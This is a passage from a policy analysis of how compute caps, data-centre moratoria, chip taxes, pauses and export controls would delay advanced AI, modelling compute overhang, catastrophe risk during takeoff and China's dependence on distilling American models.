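where g is the rate at which methods were improving when the freeze began. Take the earlier example, in which methods improve 3.7-fold a year. At that pace they would become over 700 times as efficient in five years. Under a freeze they would become about 7 times as efficient if λ is 1, meaning that twice the compute brings twice the rate of discovery, and about 17 times if λ is ½. The horizon would double once or twice in five years instead of nearly nine times.

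The effect of a limit depends heavily on which compute it covers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A cap on the size of a training run would leave most of that compute unrestricted. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warns that laws such as the EU AI Act would become less effective as developers got more of their gains from reasoning at the time of use. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

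Some estimates of how fast methods improve are higher than sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracked the least compute that any developer had used to reach each of several capability levels. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, got 16-fold a year from the median level and nearly 60-fold from a weighted average. The results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and one reader objected that a method with such a spread can't be trusted. Even so, that reader expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold over the following year. Anson Ho, the lead author of the benchmark study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and settled on tenfold a year, but warned that his answer might change from day to day.

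| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Scher's figure, unlike the others, describes how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with little compute. This is easier than creating a new capability because developers know it is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. If a limit on compute stopped everyone from training the large model, nobody could distil it. The higher figures are therefore more alarming for a policy meant to keep existing capabilities from spreading than for one meant to stop new capabilities from appearing.

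Some of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on compute continuing to grow. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady improvement because developers keep using it in bigger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence on compute with an extreme case in which capability equals T × A or T × T, whichever is smaller, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is stuck at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further adds nothing.

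If progress works at all like this, a fixed cap on training compute weakens more slowly than a constant threefold rate implies. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate by a factor of 100,000 to reach the scale of recent models. Anson Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which may help even without larger runs. He points out that models improved during the year before his review although training compute hardly grew.

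### Whether AI research can speed itself up

All these estimates cover a period when people did nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would contribute enough to research to keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Their figures imply that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of methods, which adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort again, which is an increase of about 15 per cent for each point.

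The actual figure is estimated at no more than about 9 per cent per index point. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made software engineers any faster. By the April survey, 16 index points later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out at about 0.09 per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). At this rate, a gain of 4.5 points raises research effort by about half, so each round of improvement is weaker than the one before. Progress would therefore slow if compute and staff stopped growing, and a limit on compute would still delay advanced AI.

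I wouldn't rely heavily on this result. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the whole fourfold speed-up came in the last nine of those 16 points, the recent figure is already 15 per cent. The threshold is also uncertain, because the calculation assumes that methods improve threefold a year, which is lower than any estimate in the table. All else equal, sixfold progress lowers the threshold to 9.4 per cent and tenfold progress lowers it to 7.3 per cent, which is below the current estimate for AI research.

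Other corrections have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt the fourfold figure, and coding is only part of research. Research inputs have been growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If the same progress requires that much more input, the threshold is higher. The evidence doesn't settle whether the industry is above or below it.

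Compute would still matter past the line. AI systems doing research run on chips and need more chips to test their ideas, so a ceiling on a company's total compute would limit both the number of these systems and their experiments. They might also use up the easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so no AI could more than double its speed. A burst of progress that depended on such gains would soon fade. But during the burst, halving the growth of compute could delay advanced AI by much less than the 13 months in the earlier example.

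Governments have a reason to restrict compute early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Restrictions could therefore be much less effective if a government waited for visible acceleration before imposing them. In the same model, companies that share their improvements can make the industry self-amplifying even if no single company is. This is a possible drawback of plans, such as Plan A, that would open AI research to everyone.

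### Stopping data-centre construction

Governments may restrict compute for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium. *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance and reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium. But in November, after midterm elections in which data centres were a major issue, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026).

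The Sanders bill would halt new projects to build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation and explicitly lifted the ban. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists what that legislation might cover, including electricity bills, the environment, lost jobs, union labour and oversight of AI systems. Congress could address most of that list without making advanced AI safer. The ban might therefore end just when extra time was most valuable, or continue for years because of a dispute over electricity prices.

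A moratorium would also leave existing data centres running, and companies could shift more of their capacity to research. Suppose a company devotes half its compute to research and half to customers. Raising the research share to three quarters would give it 1.5 times as much compute for research. World AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so this change would make up for about four months of lost growth. The company would lose revenue, and might not be able to keep this up for long.

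The larger uncertainty is how much construction would move abroad. A ban on building data centres in the United States wouldn't stop factories from making chips, and the chips that would have gone into those data centres could be sold to buyers elsewhere. The table shows how much this matters in a simple case. It assumes that the United States would otherwise have hosted 70 per cent of new capacity, that world capacity would have grown 3.3-fold a year, and that horizons now double every four months, with their growth slowing in proportion to growth in compute. The delay is for the same milestone as before, from 16-hour to month-long tasks.

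| Share of blocked construction that moves abroad | Yearly growth in world compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7-fold | 17 months |
| A quarter | 2.1-fold | 8 months |
| Half | 2.5-fold | 4 months |
| Three quarters | 2.9-fold | Under 2 months |

The 70 per cent is an illustration, but the pattern would be similar for other large shares. If even a quarter of the construction moved abroad, half of the delay would be lost, because capacity compounds. How much would move probably depends on how long companies expected the ban to last. A foreign site needs land, power and permits, so few companies would rebuild abroad because of a six-month pause. If they expected the ban to last five years, many would, and American developers could rent the capacity once it was ready. Export controls might keep some of the chips out of China, but not out of every country with spare electricity.

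A single state has even less influence. When Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, developers could still look for sites in other states. Such a pause might delay a particular data centre considerably but hardly affect total computing power.

The table also overstates how much a moratorium would delay AI, because it assumes that progress slows immediately. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the time between acquiring compute and finishing an AI system with it. If a moratorium took a year to reduce the compute available for research, most of the 14 months to the milestone would already have passed.

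### Taxing chips

A tax on AI chips would be easier to adjust than a ban on construction, but a constant tax would have a small effect. Suppose that a 100 per cent tax doubles the price of chips and that companies spend as much on them as they would have without the tax. They would buy half as many, and their total compute would eventually fall to half of what it would have been. Since their compute would still double every seven months, every capability that depends on it would arrive about seven months late, and the delay would not grow.

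The tax has to keep rising to go on slowing progress. Halving the growth rate of compute means cutting yearly growth from 3.3-fold to about 1.8-fold. If budgets don't change, the price of chips must rise by a factor of 1.8 each year to achieve this. After three years chips would cost six times their untaxed price, a tax of 500 per cent. Companies that expected this would buy as many chips as they could before each increase. They might also spend more than planned if investors thought that advanced AI was worth the higher price. As with a moratorium, a tax in one country also gives companies a reason to put their chips in another.

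Taxed companies would also choose which work to cut. A company that needed money would keep serving its paying customers and cut experiments, which is what a government seeking delay would want. A company that believed it was close to automating its own research might keep the experiments and serve fewer customers. The government could tax only the compute used for research, but tax inspectors would then have to work out what each chip was doing, as the auditors would under the AI Futures Project's compute shares.

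## Whether progress catches up after a pause

When a pause in AI development ends, companies may own many more chips than they did when it began. People in AI policy call this accumulated computing power a compute overhang. Companies could use it to run more experiments and train bigger models, so progress could speed up and recover some of the lost time. This faster progress could also be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced.

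### The objection since 2023

The objection became prominent in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, describes the letter as a compromise that hardly anyone really supported, including its signers. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. A pause might also slow the search for better methods only slightly while hardware kept improving, leaving the world worse off when the pause ended.

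A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the same debate, takes the milder view that progress would gradually make up part of the delay. *We're not ready* expresses more concern about a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that still lets companies improve their methods and build more data centres. If such a ban lapsed, or if someone found a way to scale up AI that the ban didn't cover, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused.

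Some people who favour a pause, including Bostrom, share the concern. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and thinks it could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore includes a scheme for mutually assured destruction of compute. The group worries less about a purely American slowdown, which would be too short for as much unused compute to build up.

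AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring an overhang by how much leading companies could quickly increase their training compute if they were allowed to. A company that resumes training after a pause might only grow at its old rate, or it might catch up to where it would have been without the pause. *Cruxes for overhang* puts the outcome "somewhere in the middle", but its author doesn't know where.

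### How much of the delay survives

A recent economic model gives a more exact answer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a takeoff in which capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that surpasses top human experts. Its progress equation is

speed of progress = constant × (x × K)^ε × e^(ρF).

Here K is compute, x is the share of compute used for capability research, and ε is the research elasticity. The last factor in the formula is AI's contribution to research, which grows as models improve. Gan takes an 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project and assumes that compute doubles every six months and ε is one half. Research capacity, (x × K)^ε, then doubles every year, because compute quadruples and the square root of four is two.

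Dividing both sides by e^(ρF) leaves research capacity alone on the right. This means that reaching any given level of capability takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up over time. Let g be the growth rate of research capacity. By month t, a company at full speed has accumulated a total proportional to e^(gt) − 1. If it stops at month z for d months, it misses the amount it would have accumulated between z and z + d, and has to make that up afterwards. A milestone due at t_full therefore arrives at t_pause, where

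e^(g × t_pause) = e^(g × t_full) + e^(gz) × (e^(gd) − 1).

The strength of AI's contribution to research, ρ, has dropped out, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's guess about it.

When research capacity doubles yearly, e^(gt) is 2^(t/12). For a 12-month pause that starts at month 12 of an 18-month takeoff, the right-hand side is

2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) × (2^(12/12) − 1) ≈ 2.83 + 2 = 4.83.

The takeoff therefore ends at about month 27.3 (12 × log₂ 4.83), which is 9.3 months late. The company restarts with twice the research capacity and does the last six months' work in 3.3 months. The first milestone after the restart is a year late, and the midpoint of the capability scale, due at about month 15, is ten and a half months late. No milestone arrives early, because the pause always increases the right-hand side.

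| Pause | Delay to the end of takeoff | Time from restart to the end | Time the same work would have taken without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, from month 0 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months | 18 months |
| 12 months, from month 12 | 9.3 months | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| 24 months, from month 12 | 19.7 months | 1.7 months | 6 months |
| 60 months, from month 12 | 54.2 months | About a week | 6 months |

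An early pause loses more of its delay because the company has more work left to do at the higher speed. By the same equation, a six-month pause that began three years before the end of takeoff would postpone the end by less than a month, so critics of the 2023 letter had a point. But a company can't recover more time than it had left, so a five-year pause at month 12 would lose at most six months of its delay, however many chips pile up. Judged only by how much a pause postpones the end of takeoff, the overhang objection is strong against short, early pauses and weak against long ones. The other worry is how fast progress would be after the pause. In the last row, the company would make half a year's progress in a week.

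### When a pause makes the takeoff safer

Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability the company adds. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

If the hazard adds up to H over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the AI Futures Project's example, this probability is 75 per cent at full speed. The two sources of hazard contribute equally.

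During a pause the company trains nothing stronger, so step hazard stops, but the danger from its existing model continues. The figures here assume that safety research achieves nothing. The pause adds months with the present model, and faster progress afterwards leaves fewer months with each stronger one. Total step hazard stays the same because the company still makes the same total gain in capability. A 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.03 to H during the wait and removes 0.20 later, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 70 per cent. In this case the overhang reduces the danger. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 increases the danger, because the company spends the year with a model that is already hazardous. Starting at month 15 raises the probability to nearly 83 per cent.

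The benefit of catching up depends on the questionable assumption that training a stronger model is no more dangerous when a company hurries. In the worked example, the company moves twice as fast just after the restart as it would have at the same level without a pause. If that also made each step twice as dangerous, the extra step hazard could outweigh the time saved. This seems quite possible, since people would have less time to examine each model before it helped build the next. Gan acknowledges that catching up could then add risk.

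Useful safety research can make a much larger difference. Suppose that it reduces later hazards at a rate m per month, that the hazard still ahead is A, and that the present model's hazard is w per month. If the company afterwards develops AI at its original pace, a pause lowers the risk when

m × A > w.

With Gan's illustrative values of m = 0.10, A = 0.8 and w = 0.02, the condition holds easily. A 12-month pause reduces the hazard ahead from 0.8 to 0.8 × e^(−1.2), or about 0.24, but adds about 0.14 during the wait. The probability of catastrophe falls from 55 to 32 per cent. If m were only 0.01, the same pause would raise that probability from 55 to 61 per cent.

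What companies do during a pause therefore matters. In the main scenario, a well-timed 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if capability researchers' compute moves to safety, and by 12 if all compute goes to customers. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the reductions are 21 and 6 points. These figures are not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start, with no growth in compute, reduces the probability from 75 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent is the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, its cap on risk.

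Some people fear that a pause would leave researchers less time with the most informative models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that this objection assumes both that most progress on alignment comes from studying nearly superhuman models and that the rebound after a pause is much faster than ordinary progress. The second assumption is true in the worked example. Researchers gain a year with a model about 30 per cent of the way up the scale, but the company then covers the top half in 1.7 months instead of 2.9. Considering only the time lost in the top half, the trade is worthwhile if a month with the weaker model teaches researchers more than about a tenth as much as a month with the stronger ones. That condition is easy to meet unless the weaker model's problems have little in common with those of its successors.

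A later pause gives researchers a stronger model to study, as Bostrom recommends, but that model is also more dangerous to have around for a year. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models advance. In this case, the best time to begin a year's pause is about month nine. That pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start, so the date matters much less than whether there is a pause.

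### Whether chips would keep accumulating

All the delays in the table above assume that compute grows at its usual rate, about fourfold in one year and a thousandfold in five, whatever companies are allowed to do with it. The five-year figure is hard to believe because companies would have less reason to expand that much if they could not improve their models, though they might still buy many more chips to serve customers.

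The model can show how much this matters. Suppose that compute grows by a factor M during the pause and then returns to its usual growth, and that r months of full-speed work remain. After the restart, the company needs

12 × log₂[1 + (2^(r/12) − 1)/√M]

months to finish. The next table gives the resulting delay for a 12-month pause.

| Compute at the restart, compared with the start of the pause | Delay if the pause starts at month 0 | Delay if it starts at month 12 |
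|---|---|---|
| Half | 16.1 months | 14.0 months |
| The same | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Twice as much | 8.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Four times (usual growth) | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |
| Eight times | 2.6 months | 8.4 months |

If investment collapsed and companies retired old chips without replacing them, the delay could last longer than the pause. Heavy stockpiling would shorten the delay, but probably not enough to make advanced AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. For the early pause to have that effect, compute would have to grow nearly twentyfold during the year. The later pause could not have that effect, because it lasts longer than the remaining work would have taken.

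Companies would have some good reasons to keep buying chips during a pause. Under the AI Futures Project's crudest rule, sales of existing models would still bring in revenue. Chips bought to serve customers could later be used for research. If companies expected the pause to be short, each would also want to have the most chips when it ended.

But investors also pay for data centres because they expect better models. A pause with no clear end would weaken that expectation, and companies might cancel orders. Lost chip production would preserve more of the delay than postponed spending would, because a company can spend its money later, perhaps on a better chip, but a factory that stands idle for a year can't make that year's chips in the following month. An open-ended halt seems more likely than a six-month pause to cause such losses, because manufacturers would have time to cut production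 and cancel new factories.

History offers little support for a large rebound. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for technologies that leapt ahead after a break in their development, and concludes that there are none. One participant in a discussion of the post says this happened partially and briefly with land speed records, and that something similar may have happened to the US Navy between the world wars. A reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which will get cheaper during a pause. This is a fair reason to expect AI to be different, but it assumes that someone keeps paying to improve and manufacture the chips. If most of the demand comes from AI companies, a pause could slow chip progress too.

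Orders for chips and spending on new factories would be the best early evidence of whether progress would catch up. If both stayed high after governments announced a credible pause, an overhang would be likely. It would also help to know how many chips were serving customers, since moving them to research would reduce revenue. After the restart, a return of capability scores to their old trend would indicate a full catch-up, rather than a lasting delay in which scores rose parallel to the trend but stayed below it. A pause of a few weeks would reveal little, because hardly anyone would change their investment plans in response.

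Governments could also prevent the catch-up by not lifting every restriction at once. In Gan's scenario, half of compute goes to capability research before the pause. After a year in which compute quadruples, an eighth of the new total would support the same pace. If the government limited capability research to that share, every later milestone would be 12 months late, and companies could use the rest of the compute for customers or safety research. But the government would have to enforce the limit until the takeoff ended, and the spare compute would still be available if enforcement stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that in an international pause, spare compute could also help a country that broke the agreement in secret.

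## Whether one country's slowdown would delay AI worldwide

An American halt would delay AI worldwide only until a rival developed the same capabilities. If Chinese companies were six months behind and working entirely on their own, the delay would be six months, however long the halt lasted. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, reasoned similarly. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", and he concluded that every month counted.

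But Chinese companies don't work entirely on their own. If their progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown slows them too, and the worldwide delay is longer than six months. How much longer depends on what they learn from American companies and how well they could manage without it.

### What a follower learns from a leader

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a company with little compute to keep up with one that has a lot. The smaller company can improve its methods and data faster than the larger one does, copy the larger company's innovations, or use its models, for example to generate training data. The last two can help the smaller company catch up, but only better methods or data of its own give it a chance to overtake.

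The most disputed kind of borrowing is distillation, or training on a stronger model's output. American companies now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model learns by trying to solve problems. Distillation gives a trailing company's model many of the resulting skills without most of the trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months.

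Followers can also learn without using a leader's models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, mentions published research, stolen secrets and ideas that spread at house parties in San Francisco. Followers can often buy training data and practice environments for much less a few months after leading companies paid the same suppliers high prices for them. A leader's success also shows everyone else which ideas are worth pursuing. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

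Some people who build models think distillation matters less than the message counts suggest. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that reinforcement learning produces the big gains. Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the data instead, but distillation is far cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits can be massive when a company has no training process of its own for some skill, but that most distillation is routine processing of existing data. On this view, Chinese companies that lost access to American models would face higher costs and some delay but could continue.

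### How long China would need to catch up

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes China's lag from its catch-up time, which people often confuse. The lag is how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. The catch-up time is how long China would need to reach the current American level. Researchers can measure the lag from test results, but they have to forecast the catch-up time.

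Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months for the leading Chinese models that anyone can download, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Stanford's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

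These measurements use public release dates. American companies often wait months before releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk analysis therefore estimates that the true lag is about two months longer than Epoch AI's figure.

ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States at all. This figure comes mainly from an IFP estimate based on compute. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and past progress suggests that this advantage should be worth about 13 months. IFP estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation reduces the gap by 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The conversion from compute to time is uncertain, though.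 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put a smaller, tenfold advantage at one to two years.

The 13 to 14 months is what the lag would be if China had never been able to follow the United States. If the United States halted tomorrow, Chinese companies would start from their present position and still have today's American models to learn from. Two groups have directly estimated how long they would then need to catch up. The MIRI team's estimate of about six months is close to the measured lag, and would be right if Chinese companies kept up their present speed. The AI Futures Project puts the lag at four to eight months but the catch-up time at about a year, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. It presents the year as a judgement, without a calculation.

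### A model of the follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a follower to his model of takeoff:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The last term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the follower has less to learn as the gap shrinks, so it relies increasingly on its own research.

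If that research went at a constant speed, the catch-up time T and the lag L would satisfy

T ÷ L = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. With almost no diffusion the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2 and it needs a year. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, a follower with a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion.

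Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent, so the result doesn't confirm that China would need a year. The diffusion share is also sensitive to the lag. By the simpler formula, a twelve-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 per cent if the lag is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight.

IFP's compute estimate gives a partial check. In Gan's model, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support, whereas IFP's figure of a sixteenth is about 6 per cent. With 6 per cent and the same six-month lag, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about nine and a half months.

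Drawing level with a halted leader is still not the same as reaching the next milestone. Suppose the United States halts at the Automated Coder and never resumes. Once China draws level, it has nobody to learn from and must finish the takeoff by itself. With research capacity doubling yearly, Gan's 18-month takeoff requires 2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83 units of accumulated research. If the follower's own research goes at a fraction k of the leader's pace, and it draws level in month T, it finishes in month M, where

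2^(M/12) = 2^(T/12) + 1.83/k.

With Gan's values of k = 0.131 and T = 12, M is 48. The takeoff ends 30 months later than it would have at full American speed. The next table applies the formula to other followers that Gan considers, all starting six months behind.

| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Own research compared with leader's (k) | Catch-up time | Delay to the end of takeoff if the leader never resumes |
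|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 30 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 19 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 6 months |

If the leading country halts AI development, a follower that learns nothing from it limits the delay to the time the follower needs to catch up. But if China's progress depends heavily on American companies, an American halt would slow China too, and could delay advanced AI by much more than China's current lag.

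The full delay, however, would require the United States to stay halted while China overtook it. The AI Futures Project expects that Americans would instead speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. A twelve-month pause that began at the start of takeoff and ended just as China drew level would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months because of the compute overhang.

Continuing slowly would work better than stopping and then rushing. In Gan's model, the United States can stay just ahead until the end of takeoff if it devotes 0.85 per cent of its compute to capability research, instead of the usual 50 per cent. It then finishes in month 47, a delay of about 29 months. But China is almost level by the end, so the United States has no time to respond if anything goes wrong. A share of 5 per cent would leave a larger margin and still delay the end of takeoff by about 15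 months.

### Restricting development or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two options for the United States. The United States could restrict development by limiting the compute or the AI assistance that companies use for research. Or it could let development continue and make companies wait longer before releasing each new model.

ChinaTalk expects restrictions on development to cost the United States a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and is worth 13 months, or about 3.25 months for each doubling. Suppose a rule cut the compute for American capability research to a fifth. This would cost

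log₂ 5 × 3.25 ≈ 7.5 months.

American companies would still have about three times as much research compute as Chinese companies, which would give them a 5.5-month lead, although Chinese companies would close some of that gap through distillation.

Delaying releases, by contrast, postpones AI for the public and perhaps for China, but it does not postpone the world's first superintelligence. An American company would still have each new model on the same date as before, and could use it to build the next one. Suppose that following the United States saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies hold their models back for another six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries, counting unreleased models, might stay the same or even widen.

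A release delay could still help if combined with slower development, since it would preserve some of the lead that the restrictions would otherwise use up. That depends on Chinese companies still learning a lot from released models, which American companies have been trying to prevent. They now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If these defences last, a release delay would slow Chinese companies less.

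They may not last. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market in access to Claude, where some resellers also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers. Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't hide its actions when it writes software, because the model often edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where Chinese companies have borrowed most and come closest to the Americans. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

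Another objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies make better use of their chips and could win through ingenuity. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese innovations spread to the United States.

Theft could matter more than either policy. The AI Futures Project believes American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If China can steal a model soon after it exists, the United States gains almost nothing by racing ahead. A country that slowed development while quickly improving its security might reach superhuman AI with a larger lead than one that raced. A release delay wouldn't prevent theft from inside the company.

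### Rules that let a rival draw level

The case for the AI Futures Project's rules for American companies changes if China keeps racing. Gan tests several of the rules in a scenario where a race between the two countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. He assumes China learns how to make AI safe half as fast as the United States does at full speed.

| American policy while China races | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
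|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

On its own, the limit on risk would reduce the danger from American AI from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models would reduce it to 68 per cent. But if China is racing, both rules would raise the total danger (middle column). They slow American companies most towards the end of takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. This was their main attraction when only American companies counted, but it also gives China time to catch up with equally powerful and less safe AI. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly.

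This result depends on the middle column's assumption, which Gan states openly, that the first country to complete its takeoff somehow ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's. If both countries complete their takeoffs, as in the last column, neither rule makes matters worse than a race, but the pause helps only a little because it does nothing about the Chinese takeoff. The percentages describe an invented scenario, but they give a good reason to test any domestic rule against a rival that ignores it.

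### Chip controls

The United States can also try to slow China directly. For several years it has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have smuggled chips in and rented them abroad. IFP estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will review requests case by case.

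Early signs suggest that the US curbs on overseas computing are hurting Chinese developers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites reports that Zhipu's next model, due in November, could slip into 2027. A person familiar with another developer, Moonshot, said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to over a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's president has told analysts that training will slow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimated lag of three to six months for Chinese models, which could grow to as much as nine if tighter controls on distillation hold developers back further. This evidence is only weeks old, and some of it comes from unnamed sources. Companies also miss release dates for other reasons.

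The average effect may be modest. By IFP's conversion, China would be set back by less than a month and a half if it lost a quarter of its compute, and by just under three months if it lost 45 per cent. Large companies have stockpiles, and middlemen might find capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Controls would achieve more if they kept China's compute from growing, because the gap would then widen every year.

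The delay would depend partly on Chinese chip production. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that controls could strengthen Chinese policymakers' incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) replies that China's big chip programmes began before the controls did. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Memory is another bottleneck. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has begun making a type of AI memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Chinese chips are therefore unlikely to fill the gap in the next year or two, though they might over a halt lasting a decade or more.

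Whether chip controls delay AI worldwide depends on what the United States does. If American companies continue at full speed, they reach each milestone first, on the same date as they would have without the controls, and only China's timeline lengthens. Tom's Hardware reports that the new rule has left spare data-centre capacity in Asia, and American developers might rent it, which would help them slightly.

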